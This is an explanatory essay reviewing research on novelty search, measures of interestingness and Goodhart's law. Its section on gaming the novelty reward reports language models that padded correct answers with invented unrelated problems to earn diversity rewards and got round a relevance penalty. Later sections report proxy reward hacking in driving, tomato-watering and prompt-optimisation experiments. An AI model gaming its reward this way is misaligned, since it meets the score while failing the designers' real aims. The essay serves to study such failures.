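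Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, rewarded correct answers for differing from the rest of their group in wording or in the formulas they used. Rewarding both kinds of difference raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.7 to 43.1, and on three tests outside mathematics from 55.2 to 58.8. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers to which a fixed earlier copy of the model assigns a low probability. With this bonus, the model solved 36 per cent of a set of very hard questions within 32 tries, compared with 29 per cent without it.

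*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that, unlike these bonuses, applies to a whole group of answers and is based on the volume their embeddings span. For two embeddings of length 1 with similarity c, the squared volume is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones.

The formula used to reward novelty mattered, as it had for robots. An ordinarily trained model, prompted 100 times for a city to visit, recommended Tokyo 97 times. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced mostly two cities, because two groups of answers that are far apart already have a large average distance. Rewarding the volume that the answers span produced 11 cities.

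The table shows their results on primary-school mathematics questions.

| Training | Correct on first try (%) | Correct within ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Standard diversity reward | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Five times the standard weight | 77.7 | 93.3 |
| Twice the weight, with near-copies penalised more heavily | 63.5 | 91.3 |

Diversity mainly helped over several tries, and too much of it greatly reduced first-try accuracy. The last row would still look like an improvement if you measured only success within ten tries. *SPS* (2026) similarly cautions that success over many tries is only an indirect measure of exploration, because it can rise for other reasons.

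The gains in first-try accuracy are a mild form of the original effect, since rewarding something other than accuracy made the models more accurate. But correctness was always part of the reward, and most of these experiments used small models and math questions whose answers a program can check.

### Gaming the novelty reward

Restricting the bonus to correct answers was important. When Hu and colleagues rewarded diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Longer answers had more room to differ. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

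They had described their bonus as potential-based shaping, which shouldn't change the best policy. That guarantee doesn't seem to apply here, because the final potential is the diversity of the finished answer, not zero. The bonus is then an ordinary reward for diversity, which a model can pursue at the expense of accuracy.

Checking for correctness doesn't always stop a model from faking diversity. In an early version of Chen and colleagues' experiment, a program checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the question correctly and then add irrelevant material, which made its answers look diverse. For example, after working out how many coins somebody had, it started on an unrelated problem about powers of five.

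Chen and colleagues then reduced the diversity reward for text barely related to the question. The model got round this too. It correctly answered a question about a man's lunch breaks, then invented a problem about the same man's dog. The behaviour stopped only when they replaced the answer check with a second model trained to rate the quality of the whole response.

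## Does novelty track what people find interesting?

A model that adds an invented problem about a man's dog to a correct answer has produced something new that nobody wanted. Lehman and Stanley noticed the same gap between novelty and interest in their maze, where robots could keep reaching new endpoints. They concede that people would find these robots dull, even though they suggest defining open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, and each new robot could be credited with the function of reaching its particular point. They conclude that "functional complexity alone is not interesting".

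An open-ended search has no goal to test its results against, so it needs another way to decide which ones deserve attention. A novelty score is good enough for this only if it tracks what people find interesting. That connection matters little when there is a goal to test the results against.

### Pictures that people bred

Picbreeder, the website where Stanley bred a car from an alien face, is the best-known search guided by human interest. A small network generates each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its brightness. Its units compute simple functions, such as sine waves, which produce repeating patterns, and bell curves, which produce symmetrical ones. The site shows 15 pictures at a time, and NEAT breeds the next 15 from the visitor's favourites. Visitors can publish a picture, and anyone can breed new pictures from it.

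*Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) reports that visitors had published more than 8,000 pictures by May 2012. The skull took 74 generations, the butterfly 90 and the car 106, counting the generations contributed by every visitor who worked on the picture or its ancestors.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's own software could find such pictures again once they became the goal. They chose six pictures, from a very simple one that came from a random starting network to the skull. In place of the visitor, they used a score for resemblance to the target. It compared the brightness of every pixel on a grid of 128 by 128, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The difference on each of these features was

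d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

where c is the candidate's value and t is the target's. Fitness was 1 minus the square of the average d, so a perfect copy scored 1, and a run succeeded if it got above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each picture, for up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations (original) | Connections (original) |
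|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | none (5) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | none (90) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | none (74) | none (57) |

The averages cover only successful runs. A failed run tested about 4.5 million pictures, while the visitors who bred the skull went through about 1,100. The score itself seems to have been reasonable, because 19 of 20 runs succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest picture and the search had to find only the five weights.

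Woolley and Stanley attribute the failure to the stepping stones, the intermediate pictures that led to the final one. In the line that led to the eye, the pictures from about the first seven generations look nothing like an eye. A search using a more accurate measure of resemblance would have been even more likely to discard them. This is the deception argument again, and it is unusually convincing here because Picbreeder recorded the actual stepping stones.

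However, the comparison favours the visitors. The program had to reach one particular picture, while the visitors could stop at any picture they liked, and the skull stood out from thousands of others only after it had been found. Woolley and Stanley accept part of this. They write that re-breeding the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that visitors who arrive wanting a particular picture often find the site frustrating. They reply that a search may deserve credit for regularly producing interesting pictures, even if it can't repeat any one of them. That's fair, but producing interesting pictures is a different task from reaching a chosen one. The experiment shows that resemblance to these pictures was a bad guide for finding them, but not that human interest is a good guide to a picture chosen in advance.

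They also tested the objective only in its weakest form, a single score for the whole picture. A method like lexicase selection, which could keep a picture that matched only one part of the skull, might have done better. They did not run novelty search on the targets either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether novelty or interest works better.

Even the successful copies were inefficient. Those of the two simplest pictures had four to five times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley argue that a resemblance score rewards fixing one part of the picture at a time, so the network becomes a collection of patches. The networks grew early and then stayed roughly the same size, so longer runs probably don't explain much of the extra size, even though NEAT keeps adding structure. One copy of the simplest picture already had 23 connections after 440 generations, and failed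 runs that lasted all 30,000 generations ended with about as many.

### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Stanley, compared the internal workings of Picbreeder networks with those of networks they trained to output the same pictures. They trained these networks by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. To make the comparison easier, they rewrote each Picbreeder network as a conventional layered network that performs exactly the same computation. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also draw each hidden unit's output as a picture.

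The trained network reproduced the skull, but its hidden units were much less orderly. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another, so that changing a person's hair colour, for example, also changes the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder networks largely lacked both faults. When the researchers swept weights through a range of values, the Picbreeder networks were far better at varying the concepts behind the picture.

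This supports Woolley and Stanley's point about patches but weakens their other result. Evolution had failed in 20 runs to reach the skull when it was the explicit objective, but gradient descent reached it with the skull as its explicit objective. The earlier failure was therefore due to the combination of search method and score, rather than to having the picture as a goal.

It is also hard to say why the Picbreeder networks were more orderly than the trained ones. They had no fixed target, but they also grew from tiny networks, changed by mutation, and had parents chosen by people. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training, and they suggest that gradient descent might produce more orderly networks if it were used to seek novelty instead of a fixed target. Their suggestion that large language models have the same fault is a hypothesis, since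 a network that draws one picture is much simpler than a language model.

### Novelty was not the signal

Picbreeder's visitors selected the pictures that interested them, and nobody measured novelty. A visitor might pick a picture because it was unlike anything else on the site, but also because it was symmetrical or looked a little like a face. Visitors could also keep picking near-copies of a favourite to improve it, and those would have received low novelty scores. In their book, Lehman and Stanley call novelty a rough shortcut to interestingness, but Picbreeder doesn't show how rough that shortcut is.

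Woolley's dissertation combines human judgments of what is interesting with novelty search. A person picks out the interesting robots on a screen and can then use novelty search to produce a generation of novel descendants. In the deceptive maze, this method found solutions significantly faster and with smaller networks than the fully automated methods, including novelty search alone. The person therefore contributed something that the novelty measure lacked, but it may not have been a sense of what is interesting, because anyone who can see the maze can also see which robots are making progress.

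A direct test would check whether the things people singled out were more novel than the things they passed over. Before such a test existed, researchers mostly proposed better formulas.

### Learning progress and compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, has long argued that a thing is interesting to the extent that the observer can learn from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review this idea and its rivals in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They object that rewarding rarity leads a search to visit everything equally often, after which it learns nothing more. When there are too many possibilities to visit, rarity depends entirely on how someone chose to group them, which is the problem of the behaviour description again. Rewarding prediction errors has the noisy-TV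 problem.

Learning progress avoids both problems by rewarding improvement. Compression progress is a version of it that measures improvement in bits. Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to describe the observer's model, and L(D | M) the number needed to describe all the data once the model is known. If studying something changes the model from M₁ to M₂, then

progress = [L(M₁) + L(D | M₁)] − [L(M₂) + L(D | M₂)]

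Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and that stating a simple rule takes 20 bits.

| Sequence | Bits before study | Bits after study | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Alternating heads and tails, rule already known | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating heads and tails, rule not yet noticed | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

A novelty score would favour the random flips. Two random sequences of 1,000 flips differ in about 500 places, so each new sequence is far from every one the observer has already seen, however many there are. Memorising a random sequence earns no compression progress, because it only moves the 1,000 bits from the data to the model.

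The measure also explains why the maze robots become dull. Once an observer knows the layout and that robots stop all over it, they learn almost nothing from one more endpoint.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that these measures can only be calculated after the learning has taken place, but a search has to decide what to study beforehand. They therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider the shortest program that can produce the data within r steps of computation. As r increases, shorter programs may become available, and each drop in length counts as a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and they confirm the trend in three simple computing systems.

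Compression progress gives a search a sensible rule of thumb, which is to move on from things that have stopped yielding progress. But the proof concerns strings of bits and the experiments concern computer programs, so neither tests whether people find compressible things interesting. Compression progress is a theory of what ought to interest a learner, and that depends on what the learner already knows.

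### Novelty plus learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also put the observer at the centre. The group, at Google DeepMind, imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

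- **Novelty.** For every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- **Learnability.** For all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the past always makes any given future item easier to predict.

A television that shows the same kind of static forever fails the first condition. Once the observer learns how the static is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static fails the second, because seeing earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

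Hughes and colleagues account for human interest through the observer's choice of error measure, which determines which features of a thing the observer is trying to learn. Human interest isn't part of either of their conditions, novelty and learnability. In their example, a series of aircraft designs is novel to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn from it. An alien who knows everything about aircraft finds nothing new in the series, while a student of aerospace engineering finds it both novel and learnable.

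A simple example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a counter goes up or down by 1 at each flip of a fair coin, and an observer who has seen t flips wants to predict its value after T flips. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the current value, and that error is T − t. Later values are therefore always harder to predict, and watching longer always helps. After ten flips, for example, the expected error is 10 for the 20th value and 20 for the 30th, and after 15 flips the error for the 20th value has fallen to 5. The counter meets both conditions, but hardly anyone would want to watch it.

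Hughes and colleagues could reply that few people care about the exact value of such a counter, so it isn't open-ended for most people. That fits their definition, but then somebody has to know what people care about before applying the definition. Requiring learnability excludes some things that are novel and dull, such as static, but not all.

### Language models as judges

If no formula captures what people find interesting, a search could use a language model, which has learned about people from their writing. Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) propose this in *OMNI*. Lehman and Stanley invented novelty search, so by then both of its inventors had stopped relying on a formula. The group argue that hand-written measures of novelty or diversity keep rewarding the wrong things, such as many trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

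OMNI chooses which tasks a reinforcement learning agent should practise. It estimates learning progress on each task by comparing a recent average of the agent's success rate with a slower-moving one. It then prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well to predict which others people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

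The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers kept 15 of its tasks as the interesting ones. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting four pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions with up to five steps. A third used a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. Each method ran ten times, and the table gives medians.

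| Tasks learned | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in the first two tests and 60 per cent in the kitchen. When guided by learning progress alone, the agent wasted practice on boring tasks, because it could always get a little better at collecting one more piece of wood. With the language model, it hardly practised those tasks but learned more of them, roughly 68 compared with 46 under learning progress alone. This is a small version of the effect of novelty search in the maze, since the agent did better at these tasks when it mostly ignored them.

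The results are good evidence that a language model can help choose useful practice tasks. They are weaker evidence about human interest, because Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and collected no judgments from anyone else. The language model did almost as well as a filter that applied their classification perfectly, but a rule against repeating a task with a different number would also have caught the boring tasks in the main test. They also tested two other kinds of boring task, combinations of tasks and reworded versions of the same task, and the language model helped there too.

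In the kitchen test, the effects of interest and difficulty are hard to separate. The researchers asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both interesting and learnable, while the other two methods received random tasks with up to ten stages, most of which were far too hard. Much of the 13-to-two lead in tasks may come from GPT-4 suggesting easier ones. None of the three tests included a novelty score for comparison.

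Later systems extend the approach. OMNI-EPIC also has a language model write the code for new environments, and The AI Scientist uses one to review its own research ideas. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that such a model can at best imitate human judgment, and that what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could itself learn from a piece of data. These objections are serious if the aim is to improve the machine, but if the aim is to produce things that people find interesting, the model should imitate human judgment, and what matters is how well it does so.

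### What mathematicians single out

The direct test now exists for mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, a shared library of theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. Instead of asking mathematicians for ratings, Gangloff looked for three traces that their interest had left in the library:

- The people who write a file list its main results at the top. They marked 3,205 theorems in this way.
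- Curators maintain four lists of notable results, including one of 100 famous theorems.
- The comments in the library call some theorems by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these.

The library has about 237,000 hand-written theorems, so each group singled out very few. Gangloff assumes that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely it is to single it out, and models this as

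P = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …))

where P is the probability that the group singles out the theorem, each φ is a measurable feature of the theorem, each w is the weight that the group gives to that feature, and b is a constant. The features include the length of the statement, the length of the proof, and the height of the theorem, meaning the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. All of them are available as soon as somebody has proved the theorem.

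Two features measure novelty using a language model's embeddings of the theorems. The first is 1 minus the theorem's similarity to the most similar earlier result in the library. The second makes the same comparison, but only with the results that the theorem's proof uses directly.

To measure accuracy, Gangloff paired theorems that a group had singled out with others from the same branch of mathematics, and counted how often the program ranked the chosen theorem higher. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

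| Ranked by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features combined | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Height of the chain beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Novelty against earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Novelty against results used in the proof | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.410 |
| Language model judging the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |

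Every feature did worse alone than the combination did, but novelty did much worse than the best features. It ranked curated and named theorems no better than chance. (Another of Gangloff's appendices gives 0.57, 0.51 and 0.47 for novelty against earlier results, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The second novelty score fell below 0.5, so the theorems that people singled out tended to resemble the results they were built from. Gangloff's main text describes the opposite relationship, but the accuracies and the negative weight in the appendix both support this reading.

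In the model that fits all three groups together, novelty against earlier results is one feature among many, and its weight is positive. For main results the weight is 0.36, so if everything else about a theorem stays the same, being one standard deviation more novel multiplies the odds that its authors mark it as a main result by e^0.36, or about 1.43. By comparison, the curators' weight for the height of the chain is 1.16, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. Novelty may help to separate theorems that are otherwise alike, but it isn't the main feature that distinguishes them.

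Surprise, a related measure, did even worse. Gangloff measured it by how poorly a general-purpose language model predicted each statement, which is close to the prediction-error bonus in reinforcement learning. In about 70 per cent of pairs, the theorem on a curated list was the less surprising one, and the same was true of named theorems. This may partly be because famous theorems appeared in the model's training data. Gangloff hid their names, but a well-known statement can be recognisable without its name.

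The three groups largely agreed about what mattered. A single set of weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of each group's accuracy above chance. These weights favoured theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and relied on deep chains of results from several branches of mathematics. So there seems to be something fairly consistent to measure in this library, and novelty alone measures it poorly.

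The language model did rather well as a judge, and adding its rating to the features raised the accuracies to 0.813, 0.871 and 0.844. Other comparisons of language models with people gave mixed results. Gangloff cites one in which language models did not reliably match human judgments of mathematical problems, and another in which GPT-4o predicted with an accuracy of about 0.67 which research ideas experts would find interesting. Gangloff also cites a survey in which experts named six things that make a geometry theorem interesting: simplicity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value. Surprise is the closest of these to novelty.

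### What the library leaves out

These results are strong evidence against using novelty alone to rank theorems, but they can't show that novelty is irrelevant to interest. Every theorem in Mathlib, including those nobody singled out, is there because somebody thought it worth adding, so the library has no equivalent of the endless maze endpoints. Novelty could be essential for keeping out repetition but useless for ranking what remains. Similarly, picking basketball players by height works well in the general population but much less well within a professional team, where everyone is already tall.

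The study could also miss a preference for moderate novelty. In Gangloff's model, more of a feature either always makes a theorem more interesting or always makes it less so. If people preferred theorems that were neither too familiar nor too strange, as theories of learning progress would suggest, the preferences at the two ends could cancel out and leave an accuracy near 0.5. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against "the newer the better" than against any role for novelty.

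Novelty in the library can also differ from novelty in history, because Gangloff's program compares a theorem with others that could have come before it in Mathlib's files, and people often add old theorems after newer ones. A result that astonished mathematicians in 1800 may now be one of dozens of similar theorems.

Gangloff also acknowledges that singling out a theorem is not quite the same as finding it interesting. Famous authors attract more attention, names tend to go to whoever came first, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. The labels don't show why a theorem was chosen. They also come from specialists, and mathematicians may value depth in a way that Picbreeder visitors do not.

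A filter built from the combined features could pick out a deep theorem from a list of minor ones but still fail to distinguish it from a pointless variation, which matters for any search that produces many variations. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, and kept those that software could prove. Without the features that leaked information from the surrounding text, a program trained on the rest put the real theorem first in 33 per cent of the groups, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. This small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variant that the program had not trained on.

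Definitions were even harder to predict. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them prove later, which makes it a stepping stone. The amount of later work that used a definition predicted with an accuracy of 0.677 whether authors had marked it as a main one. Features available when the definition was written reached only 0.609, and the language model only 0.549. Gangloff then took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used two years later. Once the prediction accounted for how much people were already using each definition, its form, including its novelty, did not improve the prediction.

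## Goodhart's law and the conditions under which a proxy helps

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, noted that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Novelty search looks like a counterexample, because making a proxy the target led to better results than targeting the true objective.

Deception and Goodhart's law describe different failures. In the hard maze, the distance-guided search failed to improve its score because its robots got stuck in a dead end. In a Goodhart failure, the search raises its score, but something else the designer cares about suffers. Deception is therefore mostly a problem for weak optimisers, and Goodhart's law for strong ones.

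### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure. Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. Suppose

M = G + noise

where M is the proxy and G is the goal. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also got lucky with the noise. If G and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the expected G is half of M, so a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The designer will be disappointed, but the candidate with the highest M is still the best choice. This kind of error alone doesn't make a proxy harmful.

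In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values where its relationship to the goal changes. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed well up to its design limit but give readings that are too low beyond it. Novelty search had a similar problem in the maze without outer walls, where reaching new endpoints took no skill.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

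### When pushing a proxy further does harm

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a proxy can help at first and then do harm. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If η is this list of frequencies and R lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected total reward is

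J = η · R

which means multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up the results. All the possible lists of frequencies together form a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in that shape.

Suppose, for example, that the true reward is how far east a walker gets, while the proxy rewards progress in a direction 60 degrees north of east. Following the proxy for one metre takes the walker half a metre east. The walker then meets a wall that runs 30 degrees west of north. Sliding along the wall for another metre raises the proxy by a further 0.5 but takes the walker half a metre back west, cancelling the earlier gain in true reward.

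If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a walker who starts away from the walls gains true reward at first. Each new wall changes the walker's direction and may turn the gain into a loss, though this is less likely when the angle is small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested Goodhart's law on small artificial tasks, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the policy that fully optimised the proxy earned less true reward than an earlier policy. The drop was smaller for agents trained mainly for immediate rewards. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often proxies designed by people fail.

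They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the search should stop once

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × |R₁|

where |R₁| is the largest possible gain per unit of distance. In the example, |R₁| is 1 and sin 60° is about 0.87. The walker gains 1 per metre before the wall and 0.5 along it, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

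In the experiments, the rule always prevented a drop, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the task. It has to be conservative because it has no information about which side of the proxy the true reward lies on. If the true reward had pointed 60 degrees to the other side, following the wall would have led straight towards it, but the rule would still have stopped the walker. The rule can fail to prevent a drop if the designer underestimates the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

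This analysis assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a fixed proxy. Novelty isn't fixed, because a behaviour becomes less novel as more robots repeat it. The angle between novelty and the true reward therefore isn't fixed either.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

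In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everybody's journey. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised it, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck behind them never got on.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

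true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If the same proxy gain comes with a χ² of 25, the lower limit falls to −1.25, so the true reward may have dropped. The result applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

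This suggests rewarding the proxy but penalising unfamiliar behaviour. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength tried.

| Task (higher is better) | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
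| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while adding the penalty produced one better than the base policy. In the tomato task, the proxy with a penalty beat training on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues had included as an upper limit. That task's proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared wet. The penalty probably helped by keeping the robot close to a base policy that already watered tomatoes fairly well, so the result is weak evidence for the proxy itself.

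Novelty search does nearly the reverse, because it rewards robots for behaving in unfamiliar ways. If that is safe in a maze, it must be for some reason other than this theorem.

### Why a limited agent can use a limited proxy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. An untrained robot with random behaviour achieves little, good or bad, because it just falls over. A very capable robot that maximised an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, which lies between these two cases. They prove that avoiding catastrophe on average requires at least

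(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here q is the average value from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. To find p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, and use the highest such chance for any outcome.

If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

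That is still less than 300 kilobytes, so the result is worrying only for much more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks have such values. They estimate that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome could take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

Their proof assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others. Learning that one outcome is terrible then wouldn't help predict the value of an almost identical one, which isn't how human preferences work. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum.

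Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy within that limit gently enough will do better than untrained behaviour. This requires that some of the best untrained policies can turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees only some improvement and doesn't specify which proxy to use or how strongly to optimise it.

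The simulated bird in the optimal reward problem also gained from a different reward only while its planning was limited, but for another reason. The designer had stated the bird's goal exactly, and the extra reward made up for the bird's weaknesses. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer can't state the goal exactly, and the agent's weakness keeps it from exploiting mistakes in the stated goal.

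### Guiding a search and judging its results

All three formal results concern the policy an agent ends up with after optimising a proxy. Novelty search uses the proxy only to guide the search, and uses the true objective to select the result.

Goodhart's law concerns G(x*), the true-objective score of x*, the candidate with the highest proxy score. Novelty search returns the highest G(x) among all the candidates it has visited, and that score can never be lower than G(x*). The invented scores below show how much the two can differ.

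| Candidate | Search guided by | Novelty | True quality | Score on a flawed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Novelty | 9 | 5 | 95 |
| N2 | Novelty | 7 | 20 | 25 |
| N3 | Novelty | 6 | 90 | 85 |
| N4 | Novelty | 4 | 35 | 40 |
| O1 | Objective | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| O2 | Objective | 2 | 58 | 55 |
| O3 | Objective | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The most novel candidate, N1, is almost worthless, but picking by true quality gives N3, which is much better than anything the objective-guided search found. The novelty-guided candidates are worse on average (37.5 against 56), but this doesn't matter if only the best one counts.

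A search needs to visit only one good candidate, but somebody must be able to recognise it. With the flawed check, the novelty-guided search returns N1 and the objective-guided search returns O3, so the objective-guided search now wins by 60 to 5.

A flawed check becomes more of a problem as the search tests more candidates. Suppose a check passes every real solution and wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000. A search that tested 250,000 candidates, the limit in the maze experiment, would produce about 250 false successes. If it also found five real solutions, only about 2 per cent of the candidates that passed would be real solutions. Novelty search may be especially exposed to this because it looks for unusual candidates, which a check's designer is least likely to have anticipated.

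Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that selection can exploit a score's mistakes even without training. In one example, an automated search for better prompts raised the share of explanations that a judging model accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The winning prompt had copied vocabulary that the judging model favoured, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi recommends keeping some evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. An inaccurate score is not always harmful, though, since one that is always ten points too high still ranks every candidate correctly.

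The difference between guiding a search and judging its results explains why novelty search doesn't contradict Goodhart's law, but not why it works. Random selection had the same exact check in the hard maze and usually failed, because a check doesn't help unless the search produces something worth picking.

### Would an agent that plans need novelty?

A sceptic could say that novelty search won because its competitors were short-sighted. An agent that could plan would accept a worse position now for a better one later, and would explore the maze to find the way out. More generally, any competent agent would seek novelty when it helped achieve its goal.

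Bayesian optimisation already works somewhat like this. It uses a statistical model to predict how well untested candidates will score, and it tests those whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. If a pure search for novelty were better on some problem, an agent with a goal could decide to run one.

A reader's comment on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggests solving the maze with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight-line distance, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If a route hits a dead end, A* goes back to the next most promising one, so it will find a way through any finite grid maze that has one. The distance measure that misled the evolutionary search therefore works well for an algorithm that keeps track of alternative routes.

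However, A* finds a path through a map, while Lehman and Stanley wanted a network that could steer a robot. To find one, A* would have to search among networks, and a robot's distance from the exit is a poor estimate of how many more mutations its network needs.

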